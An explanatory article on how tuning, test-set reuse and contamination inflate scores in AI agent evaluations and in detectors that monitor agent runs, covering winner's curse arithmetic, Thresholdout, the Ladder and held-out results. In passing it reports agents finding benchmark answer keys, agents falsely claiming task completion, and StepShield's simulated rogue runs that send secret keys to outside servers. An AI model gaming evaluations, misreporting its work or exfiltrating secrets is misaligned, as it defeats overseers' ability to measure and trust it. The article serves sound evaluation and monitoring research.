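# Preregistration and held-out cases in AI agent evaluation

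## How tuning can spoil an agent evaluation

An AI agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which researchers call the scaffold. The model works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database, and the scaffold gives the model instructions and carries out its calls. Researchers evaluate an agent by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Related studies evaluate detectors, which are rules, trained classifiers or prompted language models that read the record of an agent's run and flag failures or attacks. In both kinds of study, researchers make many adjustments while they can see the scores, so a good final score may reflect those adjustments as well as the quality of the system.

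Researchers have three main safeguards against this. In preregistration, they make a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before the data exist or before anyone has looked at them. Held-out cases are test items that researchers use only to measure the finished system. Correction for multiple comparisons sets a stricter threshold for statistical significance when researchers run several tests, because one of them may appear significant by chance.

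### An agent study from start to finish

Each case in an agent evaluation is a task with a starting state and a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set that OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 cases, each built from a real problem report in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the project's code and has to fix the problem. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before.

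The researchers then pick a model and a scaffold to test as a pair. They run the pair on every case, once or several times, while software records each message, tool call and tool output. Where possible, a program scores the run by checking the final state of the environment, since an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Where no program can decide, another language model, called a judge, scores the output against written criteria. Either kind of scoring can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking case by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

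Some studies add a detector for behaviour that the scores miss. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the records from several of these sets for such behaviour. On one set of web tasks, they found eight runs in which the agent had found the answer key or a paper containing the answers. To evaluate such a detector, researchers need a different kind of case, a recorded run that has been labelled good or bad, usually by a human reader.

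Each of these stages involves choices, most of which have no obviously right answer. The prompt is the clearest example. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested how well agents could reuse neuroscience data. The researchers revised their prompt after watching how the agents failed, and the scores rose significantly. The gain may be entirely real, but if they used the same datasets to find the failures and to measure the new scores, the gain on other datasets will probably be smaller.

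Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, can matter just as much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one model solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same scaffold. Temperature made no detectable difference for another model, so no single correction applies to all models.

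A scaffold's effect also depends on the model. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. A researcher who reports results from only one of the two scaffolds therefore partly determines which company's models look stronger.

When the scoring program can't parse a reply, researchers must also decide whether to ask again, count a failure or drop the case. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) collected new replies until fewer than 10% were unscorable, and excluded any model's score on a benchmark where more than 75% stayed unscorable. These rules are sensible, but somebody could change them after seeing which models they help. The set of cases can also shrink for practical reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for 484 of the 500 tasks,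 the ones it could validate on its own machines. Epoch AI also reports a significant upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026, which makes scores from before and after hard to compare.

A detector study also requires choosing a threshold (the score above which the detector raises a flag) and a headline metric. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty such choices. Because the choices combine, three prompts, three temperatures and three parsing rules already make 27 versions of one study.

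### Twenty prompts and fifty cases

Suppose a team writes twenty versions of a detector's prompt. Each has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that it would classify 70% of a very large number of runs correctly, so none is better than the others. The team doesn't know this, so it tests all twenty on the same 50 labelled runs and keeps the one with the highest score.

The score of a single version on 50 cases has a standard error (the typical size of its chance deviation from the truth) of

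$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 percentage points. If the twenty versions make independent errors, their scores behave roughly like twenty draws from a normal distribution, and the highest of twenty such draws lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. So the winner scores about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 82%. That is 41 of the 50 cases where its true ability would give 35. On new cases it scores 70%.

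Each version's score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and the twelve extra points come only from reporting the highest score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its size depends on how many versions are compared and how many cases they are tested on. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum as 1.03 standard errors for four versions and 1.77 for sixteen, so four versions are enough to produce more than half of the inflation in the example. Adding cases reduces the inflation, but slowly. With 800 cases, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the best of twenty versions scores about 73%.

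The independence assumption overstates the excess for real prompts, because twenty rewrites of one prompt tend to fail on the same confusing runs. Shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together, so only the luck specific to each version inflates the maximum. If the errors of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The winner scores about 79% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 75% at 0.8.

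Hu and Tang measured this overlap in an experiment where small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. Between 44 and 60% of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. By the arithmetic above, the effect is still between two thirds and three quarters of what it would be under full independence, so correlation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

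Real versions also differ in true quality, so picking the best does some good, but how much depends heavily on the number of cases. With 16 cases, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1 and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the task and model. Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study in which the loops reused the same cases over many rounds of rewriting. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the loop had selected on 16 cases, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The tasks were text classification and school mathematics, so the figures don't transfer directly to agents. Agents vary more from run to run, and under Hu and Tang's model this should make the winner's curse worse, but they didn't test it.

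Fifty cases is a realistic number. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. That is reasonable advice for building an agent, since a jump from 40 to 80% is much larger than a standard error of 6.5 points. But if the same team later claims a three-point gain for a mature agent on the same fifty tasks, the difference could easily be noise.

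Even with a single prompt, a researcher can inflate a score by repeating the evaluation and reporting the best run. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores under identical settings ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model averaged 23.9%, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4%, so reporting its best run would add 2.5 points even though the agent was no better. Scores varied even at temperature 0, because the software that serves the model and the agent's environment are not perfectly repeatable.

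Selection can also happen without any tuning, because a leaderboard sorts its entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a SWE-bench Verified table with 173 entries and estimated that its top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. This overestimate is much smaller than the twelve points in the example, as one would expect with 500 tasks and strongly overlapping errors, but seven of the thirteen increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

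The team in the example can avoid the problem by fixing its choice and then scoring the chosen version once, on cases that played no part in choosing it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, build a more elaborate method on the same separation. They freeze a shortlist of candidates when the search ends and evaluate it on a separate pool of items. They also distinguish two questions that people tend to confuse: which candidate looked best on the cases at hand, and how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying would do on fresh ones. The 82% applies only to the first question.

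### Tuning contamination and training contamination

The bias in the example is tuning contamination, because the team chose its system after seeing results on the same cases used to evaluate it. This happened even though the detector's language model was not trained on those cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same point about prompts for labelling text. If the same labelled data are used both to choose a prompt and to report its performance, the estimate comes out too high, even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

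Training contamination can inflate a score even when the evaluator does everything right, with one prompt and one run. It occurs when test cases, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce a solution it has already seen. Public test sets are vulnerable because developers train models on text and code from the internet. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that test set as increasingly contaminated and recommends a different one.

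Tuning contamination and training contamination need different remedies. If a team splits a public set in half, tunes on one half and reports its score on the other, it has dealt with tuning contamination, but the model may have trained on both halves. New or private cases deal with training contamination, but they do not prevent tuning contamination if the team scores twenty prompts on them and reports the best result. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues note that the bias from ranking persists on private benchmarks for the same reason. Preregistration can limit tuning because the team fixes its choices before it sees the scores, but it cannot remove memorised answers from a model. A correction for multiple comparisons changes the standard for calling a difference significant but does not lower the inflated score. Mathematical bounds are known for how often a team can safely reuse the same held-out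 set.

Benchmark answers can also leak into an evaluation through the agent's prompt, even if the model has not trained on them and nobody has tuned to a score. Kapoor and colleagues ran a scaffold for TAU-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, whose prompt included worked examples, some of them cases from the benchmark itself. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. Keeping development cases strictly separate from held-out cases throughout the scaffold would have prevented the leak.

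### Measures, tests and two ways to misuse them

Detector studies report several measures, and the choice among them is one more thing to tune. For example, a detector might flag 40 of 50 bad runs and 95 of 950 good ones. Its recall, the share of bad runs that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of good runs that it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are bad, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Its accuracy, the share of all runs that it classifies correctly, is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% of a detector that never flags anything.

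Precision depends on the mix of good and bad runs in the test set. With equal numbers of each, the same detector would have a precision of 89%, so a researcher can triple the figure by changing only the mix. Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked a sample of the runs their detector flagged, which let them estimate its precision. To estimate recall, they would also have needed labels on runs it did not flag.

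Lowering the detector's threshold raises recall but also raises the false-positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad run higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Tuning the threshold on the test cases therefore distorts recall and the false-positive rate but not AUROC, while tuning the prompt on those cases distorts all three.

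To decide whether one detector is better than another, researchers usually compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two detectors were equally good. Many fields call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. "False positive" has another meaning here, a significant result where no real difference exists. At the 0.05 level, this happens in about one of twenty tests of equally good detectors. Twenty independent tests of such detectors have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

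P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In a detector study, a team might drop the runs that failed to parse, then shift the threshold, then switch from accuracy to recall, testing for significance after each change. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, see the same pattern in machine learning when researchers search over a model's settings for a desired result. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. A team might notice that its detector does well only on runs that involve web browsing, then write the paper as though it had set out to study browsing. Bell and Kampman's machine learning equivalent is a researcher who tries various ideas on a benchmark and publishes only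 the most promising.

Held-out cases give limited protection against either practice. A team can tune only on its development set, open the held-out set once, and still analyse the results in twenty ways. Some studies have no system to tune and no natural test set. When researchers ask whether agents bargain harder under one set of instructions than another, as Vaccaro observes, the experiment is the evaluation, and there is nothing to hold out. The researchers can still write down the comparison and the statistical test before running the experiment.

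## What theory says about using a test set more than once

Teams often score a version of their agent on held-out cases, revise it based on the result, and score the revision on the same cases. This is called adaptive reuse. Mathematicians have worked out how much it can distort a score and how many cases a team would need to prevent that. Both depend mostly on how much the team learns from each score.

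### Systems fixed in advance

Suppose a team finishes a detector and then scores it on $n$ cases, drawn independently from the kind of runs it cares about. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\left(|\text{score}-\text{accuracy}|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

If the team accepts a chance $\delta$ of such a miss, it needs $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ cases. For an error of ten percentage points ($\varepsilon=0.1$) and $\delta=0.05$, that is 185 cases. The inequality holds whatever the detector's accuracy, so it is conservative. For a detector with a true accuracy of about 70%, the normal approximation from the earlier example gives only 81.

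For several detectors, the usual tool is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. With $k$ detectors, the right-hand side above grows by a factor of $k$. So with probability $1-\delta$, all $k$ scores lie within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. The number of systems sits inside a logarithm, so extra systems cost little. For the same ten-point error, twenty detectors need about 334 cases and two hundred need about 449. It doesn't matter if some of the detectors are near copies of one another. The only condition is that the team settled the whole list before it saw any score.

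With 50 cases and twenty detectors, the formula gives an upper limit of 26 points on the error. In the earlier example, the winning detector's score was only 12 points too high on average. The formula gives a larger figure because it covers the largest of the twenty errors in 95% of draws, however accurate the detectors are.

### When each system depends on earlier scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe adaptive reuse with the equation

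$$f_t=\mathcal{A}(f_1,R_1,\dots,f_{t-1},R_{t-1}).$$

Here $f_t$ is the system the team tests in round $t$, $R_t$ is the score the team gets back, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the team's way of working, which can be anything. The second system depends on the first score, which depends on which cases happened to be in the set. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a system chosen independently of the cases, so it fails from round two onwards, and the union bound has no valid bounds for those rounds to add up.

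The argument still works with a longer list. Nobody knows in advance which twenty systems the team will test, but in principle one can list every system it might test, one for each possible history of scores. A score on $n$ cases can take $n+1$ values, so the nineteen earlier scores allow $(n+1)^{19}$ possible systems in round twenty. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this count to bound the error of a test set that returns exact scores. The bound depends on the logarithm of the count, which turns the exponent into a factor, so the error after $k$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Ten times as many rounds therefore need about ten times as many cases to keep the same error, whereas going from twenty to two hundred systems fixed in advance required only a third more.

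Applied to the running example (twenty rounds, an error of ten points, $\delta=0.05$), the count asks for about 8,800 cases. That is worse than never reusing anything. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, give the cost of drawing a fresh test set in every round as

$$n=\frac{k\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

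Each set needs 334 cases, more than the 185 for a single detector, because the team has to divide its 5% risk among twenty sets. All twenty sets together need about 6,685 cases. The team can at least move each used set into its development data.

Few agent studies have nearly this many cases. If a team split the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into twenty fresh sets, each set would have 25 tasks and the guaranteed error would be 37 points. If the team instead fixed all twenty systems first and ran each on all 500 tasks, the error would be 8 points, which is still too large to resolve the gaps of two or three points that developers often report. The required number of cases grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so cutting the error from ten points to one multiplies all of these case counts by about a hundred.

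### A high score from coin flips

Blum and Hardt show by construction that a better proof could not substantially lower the $\sqrt{k/n}$ upper limit above. Suppose 50 recorded runs have hidden labels, good or bad. A team that knows nothing about the runs submits 100 lists of labels, each made by flipping a coin for every run, and learns the accuracy of each list. Chance spreads the scores around 50%, with a standard error of 7 points. The team discards every list that scored 50% or less, then labels each run by majority vote among the remaining lists.

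The vote scores about 80% on average on these 50 runs, but its true accuracy on any new run is 50%, because a vote among coin flips is another coin flip.

The vote works because each surviving list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, on about 56% of the runs. The lists err independently, so the vote adds up their small advantages. Picking the single best list would have given only about 68%. The difference is clearer with 4,000 cases, where the best of a thousand random lists scores about 52.6% and the vote scores about 61%. Blum and Hardt ran the construction with 12,000 random labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the score, and the final vote was still only about 50% accurate on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores offers little protection, since their proof requires scores accurate only to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 1.6 points for 4,000 cases.

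The team wrote all the coin-flip lists without looking at any score, so the union bound covers them. Only the final vote is adaptive, but that one step is enough to overfit the test set. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that worst-case overfitting is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for problems with two labels.

A fairly ordinary way of building a classifier can overfit the held-out cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 development cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no attribute could predict the label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the development data, kept those that the held-out data confirmed,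 and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out data was above 63%. Checking each feature on held-out cases seems careful, so someone building a detector from features of agent runs could easily do it. The final score would be reliable only if it came from a third set of cases.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose to put a program between the analyst and the held-out cases. The analyst has full access to a development set but can reach the held-out set only through this program, which they call Thresholdout. It works as follows:

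1. Whoever runs the program sets a threshold, say four percentage points, a noise level and a budget. The program adds random noise to the threshold.
2. The analyst submits a detector, and the program computes its score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold (with a little more noise added for this comparison), the program returns the development score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score plus noise, draws new noise for the threshold and takes one unit off the budget.
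5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst learns something substantial about the held-out cases only when her development score has misled her. If a detector scores 73% on the development set and 71% on the held-out set, then, ignoring the noise, she gets back 73%. She could have computed that herself, so she learns only that the held-out score is close to it. If the scores are 82% and 70%, the detector has overfitted, and she gets back about 70%.

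The noise provides the protection by making the program's answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one held-out case would barely change the probability of any answer. If no answer depends much on any one case, the analyst can't fit her next detector to the quirks of those cases, however she uses the answers.

With probability $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true accuracy, as long as the number of submissions that overfit the development set by more than $\tau/2$ stays below the budget. The number of held-out cases needed for this guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so an analyst with a large held-out set could make a very large number of submissions if few of them overfit.

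The theorem is impractical for small test sets, however. With twenty submissions, an error of ten points, $\beta=0.05$ and a budget of one, it requires about 1.1 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they set the noise much lower in their simulation. With 10,000 held-out cases, the lower noise was enough to prevent the overfitting, though the reported accuracy was off by up to four points.

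Better constants would help, but part of the difficulty comes from the method itself, which must add enough noise to hide the influence of any single case. In a set of 50 cases, each case accounts for two points of the score. Under the simplest condition in the proof, ten-point accuracy with a budget of one would require noise averaging at least 40 points on a returned score. With 500 cases, that minimum falls to 4 points. However, the noise in the comparison with the threshold is four times as large, so the program would often fail to flag a detector that had overfitted by ten points.

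### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and a leaderboard shows each entrant's best score. The Ladder stores the best score it has published so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a margin of five points and a published score of 70%, a submission that scores 73% leaves the display at 70%, and one that scores 76% moves it to 75%.

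This blocks the majority vote because an entrant now sees a change only when a list beats the record, so most coin-flip lists return no information. Each new record makes the next one less likely, and among $k$ coin-flip lists, only about $\log k$ will set one.

The proof uses the same kind of list as before, with one entry for each history the entrant could see. With a margin of $\eta$, the published score can rise at most $1/\eta$ times, so there are far fewer histories than with exact scores. Blum and Hardt conclude that the published score stays within about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true accuracy of the best submission so far. The number of submissions has very little effect on this error, but because of the cube root, halving it takes roughly eight times as many cases instead of the usual four.

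For twenty submissions and a total error of ten points, their theorem requires at least 28,000 cases. Much of that number comes from counting histories in which the published score falls, which cannot happen. Counting only the non-decreasing histories, with a margin of two points, lowers the requirement to about 3,400 cases. That is half as many as fresh test sets would need, but still several times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

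The Ladder's guarantee applies only to the best submission so far, so a developer whose new version falls short does not learn by how much. This restriction makes the guarantee possible. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions about $n$ cases, and the Ladder avoids that limit by leaving most questions unanswered. The protection also depends on each entrant having one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one participant controls.

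Choosing the margin in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best case by case and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. When they ran 1,785 submissions from a real competition through it, with public scores based on 3,600 cases, the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the method does little harm, but it is weaker evidence of a benefit, because the competition's original leaderboard had hardly overfitted.

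The tool would be frustrating to use on a set of 50 runs. If a new detector disagrees with the old one on ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the new detector has to be right on at least seven of the ten before the displayed score changes. Real improvements of three or four points would usually go unseen. One could object that 50 runs can't establish such improvements anyway, so hiding them accurately reflects the evidence.

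### Why the worst case may not occur

Researchers who rebuilt well-known image test sets found little sign that repeated use had made the originals useless. Errors of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ would have made popular test sets useless within a few years, so theorists have since looked for reasons why ordinary research seems to produce smaller errors.

One reason is that the systems people test are similar. Mania and colleagues examined 66 models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with 50,000 test images. A typical pair of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. As with the correlated prompts in the earlier example, chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar models together. At these accuracies, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which by the earlier formula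 shrinks the winner's excess to about two thirds of what it would be with independent errors.

For models fixed in advance, the union bound allows about 257,000 to be tested on ImageNet with estimation errors under one point. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest, it reaches a hundred million. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't satisfy this assumption exactly. In the adaptive case, their theorem requires that a small set of representative systems stand in for everything the team might have tried. This is hard to check because it concerns systems that nobody built. They did examine an automatic search over network designs, which chooses later candidates based on earlier results, and found that 20 of its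 candidates agreed on 97.5% of cases.

Prompts for one language model are probably similar in the same way, since Hu and Tang's measurements imply a correlation near 0.5. But a team can also test dissimilar systems, and the coin-flip lists are harmful because they are unrelated to each other.

The worst-case gain also depends on the number of possible answers. A random guess among $m$ categories is right $1/m$ of the time, and an overall score gives little information about which of many labels is correct for a particular case. Feldman and colleagues prove that, as long as $k$ is small compared with $n/m$, the worst-case gain falls from about $\sqrt{k/n}$ to about $\sqrt{k/(nm)}$. An attacker then needs at least $m$ times as many queries to gain the same advantage.

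They also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose, starting from a trained model with 75.1% accuracy. Using the model's predictions as a guide to the likely labels gained 0.42 points after 5,200 queries. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. The gain rose to 3.0 points when they also limited the choice for each image to the model's two top-ranked categories, which made the problem more like one with two labels.

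A detector that calls runs good or bad has only two labels, so it lacks the protection that comes from having many possible labels. Agents that write code are better protected, since a random patch almost never passes the tests. But if a developer already has two candidate patches for every task and uses the benchmark score to learn which one to submit for each, the problem becomes binary again, much as it did in the best ImageNet attack.

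The last explanation is that people may use only part of the information in the scores. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Her test set then lasts much longer than the worst case suggests, even if the software would have given her exact scores. Hubis and colleagues built a system around such coarse feedback. It shows developers only which of a few bands contains the gap between their validation score and the hidden test score. For ten models, with an error of at most one point and a 1% risk of exceeding it, five bands require 108,000 test cases, compared with a total of 380,000 if each model gets a fresh test set.

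Their formulas, together with the counts above, give the following costs for twenty rounds, an error of ten points and a 5% risk.

| What the team learns in each round | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all twenty systems are final | 334 |
| Whether any system so far has failed | 456 |
| Whether this system passed or failed | 912 |
| The best score so far, with a two-point margin (Ladder, tighter count) | 3,400 |
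| The exact score, on a fresh set each time | 6,685 |
| The exact score, on the same set each time | 8,800 |

Agent developers who study their failed runs, as *Neurodata Without Boredom* did, learn more than the table allows for, since the record of a run contains far more information than a score. Even a list of which cases passed reveals too much for the theory to give a useful bound. With $n$ cases, the list can take $2^n$ forms, and putting that number into the union bound gives an error of at least 59 points after a single round, however many cases there are. This is easy to see for a detector with two labels, because a team that knows which runs the detector got wrong also knows the correct label of every run in the set.

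## How much scores fall on cases that were not used for tuning

Worst-case bounds describe the most damage that reusing a test set can do. To see what happens in practice, researchers score already tuned systems on new cases and measure how far the scores fall. Scores may fall because tuning inflated the old ones or because the new cases are harder, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

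### Rebuilt image test sets and old competitions

For years, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets, chiefly ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original collection process, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

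These large falls more likely came from differences between the new photographs and the old ones than from years of overfitting, even though Recht and colleagues had copied the original collection procedure. The models kept their order, and their new accuracies lay roughly on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. If tuning had produced much of the old scores, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most and slipped down the ranking.

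Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. Entrants see a public score on one part of the test data while they work, and the final ranking uses another part. When both parts come from the same source, the cases are equally hard, so a gap between the two scores points to overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues re-analysed Kaggle competitions in 2019 and, like Recht and colleagues, found little adaptive overfitting.

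Both projects started from finished systems, so they couldn't compare a tuned model with the same model left untuned. They inferred the effect of tuning instead.

### Tuning directly on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues made that comparison by deliberately doing what textbooks forbid. They tuned hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model trains, such as its learning rate. Each run of their experiment had four steps:

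1. Draw a random split of the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set, the last two of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters.
3. Train one model with each combination and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare the two on the test set.

They did this 30 times for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. Because the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same random draw, choosing a model by its score on one set works as well as choosing by its score on the other. The two chosen models therefore have the same true accuracy on average, and any extra points for the test-tuned model are inflation. There was no such guarantee with the rebuilt image sets.

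| Benchmark | Task | Test cases | Mean inflation (points) | Range over eight designs | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC | Spot paraphrases | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | Classify digits drawn as one-dimensional signals | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 41% |
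| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 26% |

On each benchmark, the mean inflation is between half and just under one standard error of the score. The simple winner's-curse formula predicts about two standard errors for the best of thirty equally good versions with independent errors, so the observed inflation was a quarter to a half of the prediction. Many runs show no inflation because some hyperparameter combinations are better than others and win on both sets. If the same ratio held for a detector tuned on 50 runs, the inflation would be roughly 3 to 6 points, but this is an extrapolation, since the smallest test set here had 509 cases.

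The experiment also helps explain the earlier falls on rebuilt image sets. Fregonara and colleagues scored their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images collected by Recht and colleagues. The validation-tuned models averaged 93.9% on their own test images and 86.2% on the new ones, while the test-tuned models averaged 94.0% and 86.1%. The validation-tuned models therefore lost 7.7 points, and tuning on the test images added less than 0.2 points to the loss. The 7.7 points may include some older overfitting, because all eight designs came from a CIFAR-10 leaderboard and reflect other researchers' choices.

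Fregonara and colleagues report that the inflation is statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation for 35 of them. Neither comparison is very informative. The test-tuned model has the highest test score of the 30 by definition, so the gap can never be negative, and a significant result means only that the two rules sometimes pick different models. Averaging over 30 repeated runs reduces the run-to-run noise to about a fifth of its original size but does not reduce the inflation.

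In the same study, rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. Three of the five rankings stayed identical, and the other two each had one swap between neighbours that were too close to tell apart. But the top spot can change hands if only one competitor is tuned this way. On RTE, the best model scored 73.6% with validation tuning and the runner-up 73.1%, but test tuning lifted the runner-up to 74.7%. The runners-up on MNIST-1D and MRPC would also move into first place. Detector studies often have this imbalance, since a team tunes its own detector for weeks and runs its rivals as downloaded.

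Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, at least for agents. They drew the hyperparameters at random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. They acknowledge that manual tuning could overfit more, and that their experiment measures one search, not the accumulated choices of a field. Raising the number of hyperparameter combinations from 30 to 100, with larger test sets, made no meaningful difference in the one case they tried.

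### The same detectors on new templates

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that watch coding agents, reports much larger changes. Its cases are simulated runs in which the agent sometimes goes rogue, for example by sending secret keys to an outside server. Language models wrote the runs from templates based on 127 kinds of incident, and each rogue run has a clean counterpart with the same task.

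Felicia and colleagues scored their detectors on two sets of runs, each half rogue. The first has 1,278 paired runs from templates the team used while developing its detection patterns. The second has 216 held-out runs from templates not used in development.

| Detector | Method | False-positive rate, 1,278 paired runs | False-positive rate, 216 held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 847 text patterns | 18.6% | 77.8% |
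| ConstraintGuard | 23 categories of behavioural rules | 19.7% | 25.0% |
| HybridGuard | Text patterns, then a model for unclear steps | 25.8% | 44.4% |
| LLMJudge | GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt | 36.4% | 5.6% |

StaticGuard flagged 84 of the 108 clean held-out runs. It would have flagged about 20 at its earlier rate, and chance can't explain a difference that large. Runs from the same template tend to set off the same pattern, so these 108 runs carry less information than 108 unrelated ones. But even if the set had only 18 templates and StaticGuard flagged all or none of the clean runs from each, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, far less than the 59-point rise in the flag rate.

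Felicia and colleagues argue that the clean paired runs were artificially easy for StaticGuard and artificially hard for LLMJudge because they came from the templates behind the detection patterns. The StaticGuard part of this explanation makes sense, because someone who writes text patterns with certain clean runs at hand will drop the patterns that wrongly flag those runs, but won't see which patterns wrongly flag clean runs on other tasks.

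LLMJudge's results are harder to explain by tuning. Tuning makes a detector look better on the development cases, but LLMJudge looked much worse on them. It also caught only 62% of the rogue paired runs, compared with 95% of the held-out ones. The held-out runs must have been easier for it, so the cases changed a great deal between the two sets. Some of StaticGuard's 59-point difference may therefore also come from the new cases, perhaps because they contain more harmless commands that look like attacks, but the two rates alone can't show how much.

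Which detector looks usable depends on the set of runs used to test it. StaticGuard has the lowest false-positive rate of the four detectors on the paired runs and the highest on the held-out runs. Felicia and colleagues estimate that 60% of LLMJudge's alarms would be correct if 8.1% of runs were rogue. The same calculation gives 13% with LLMJudge's recall and false-positive rate from the paired runs.

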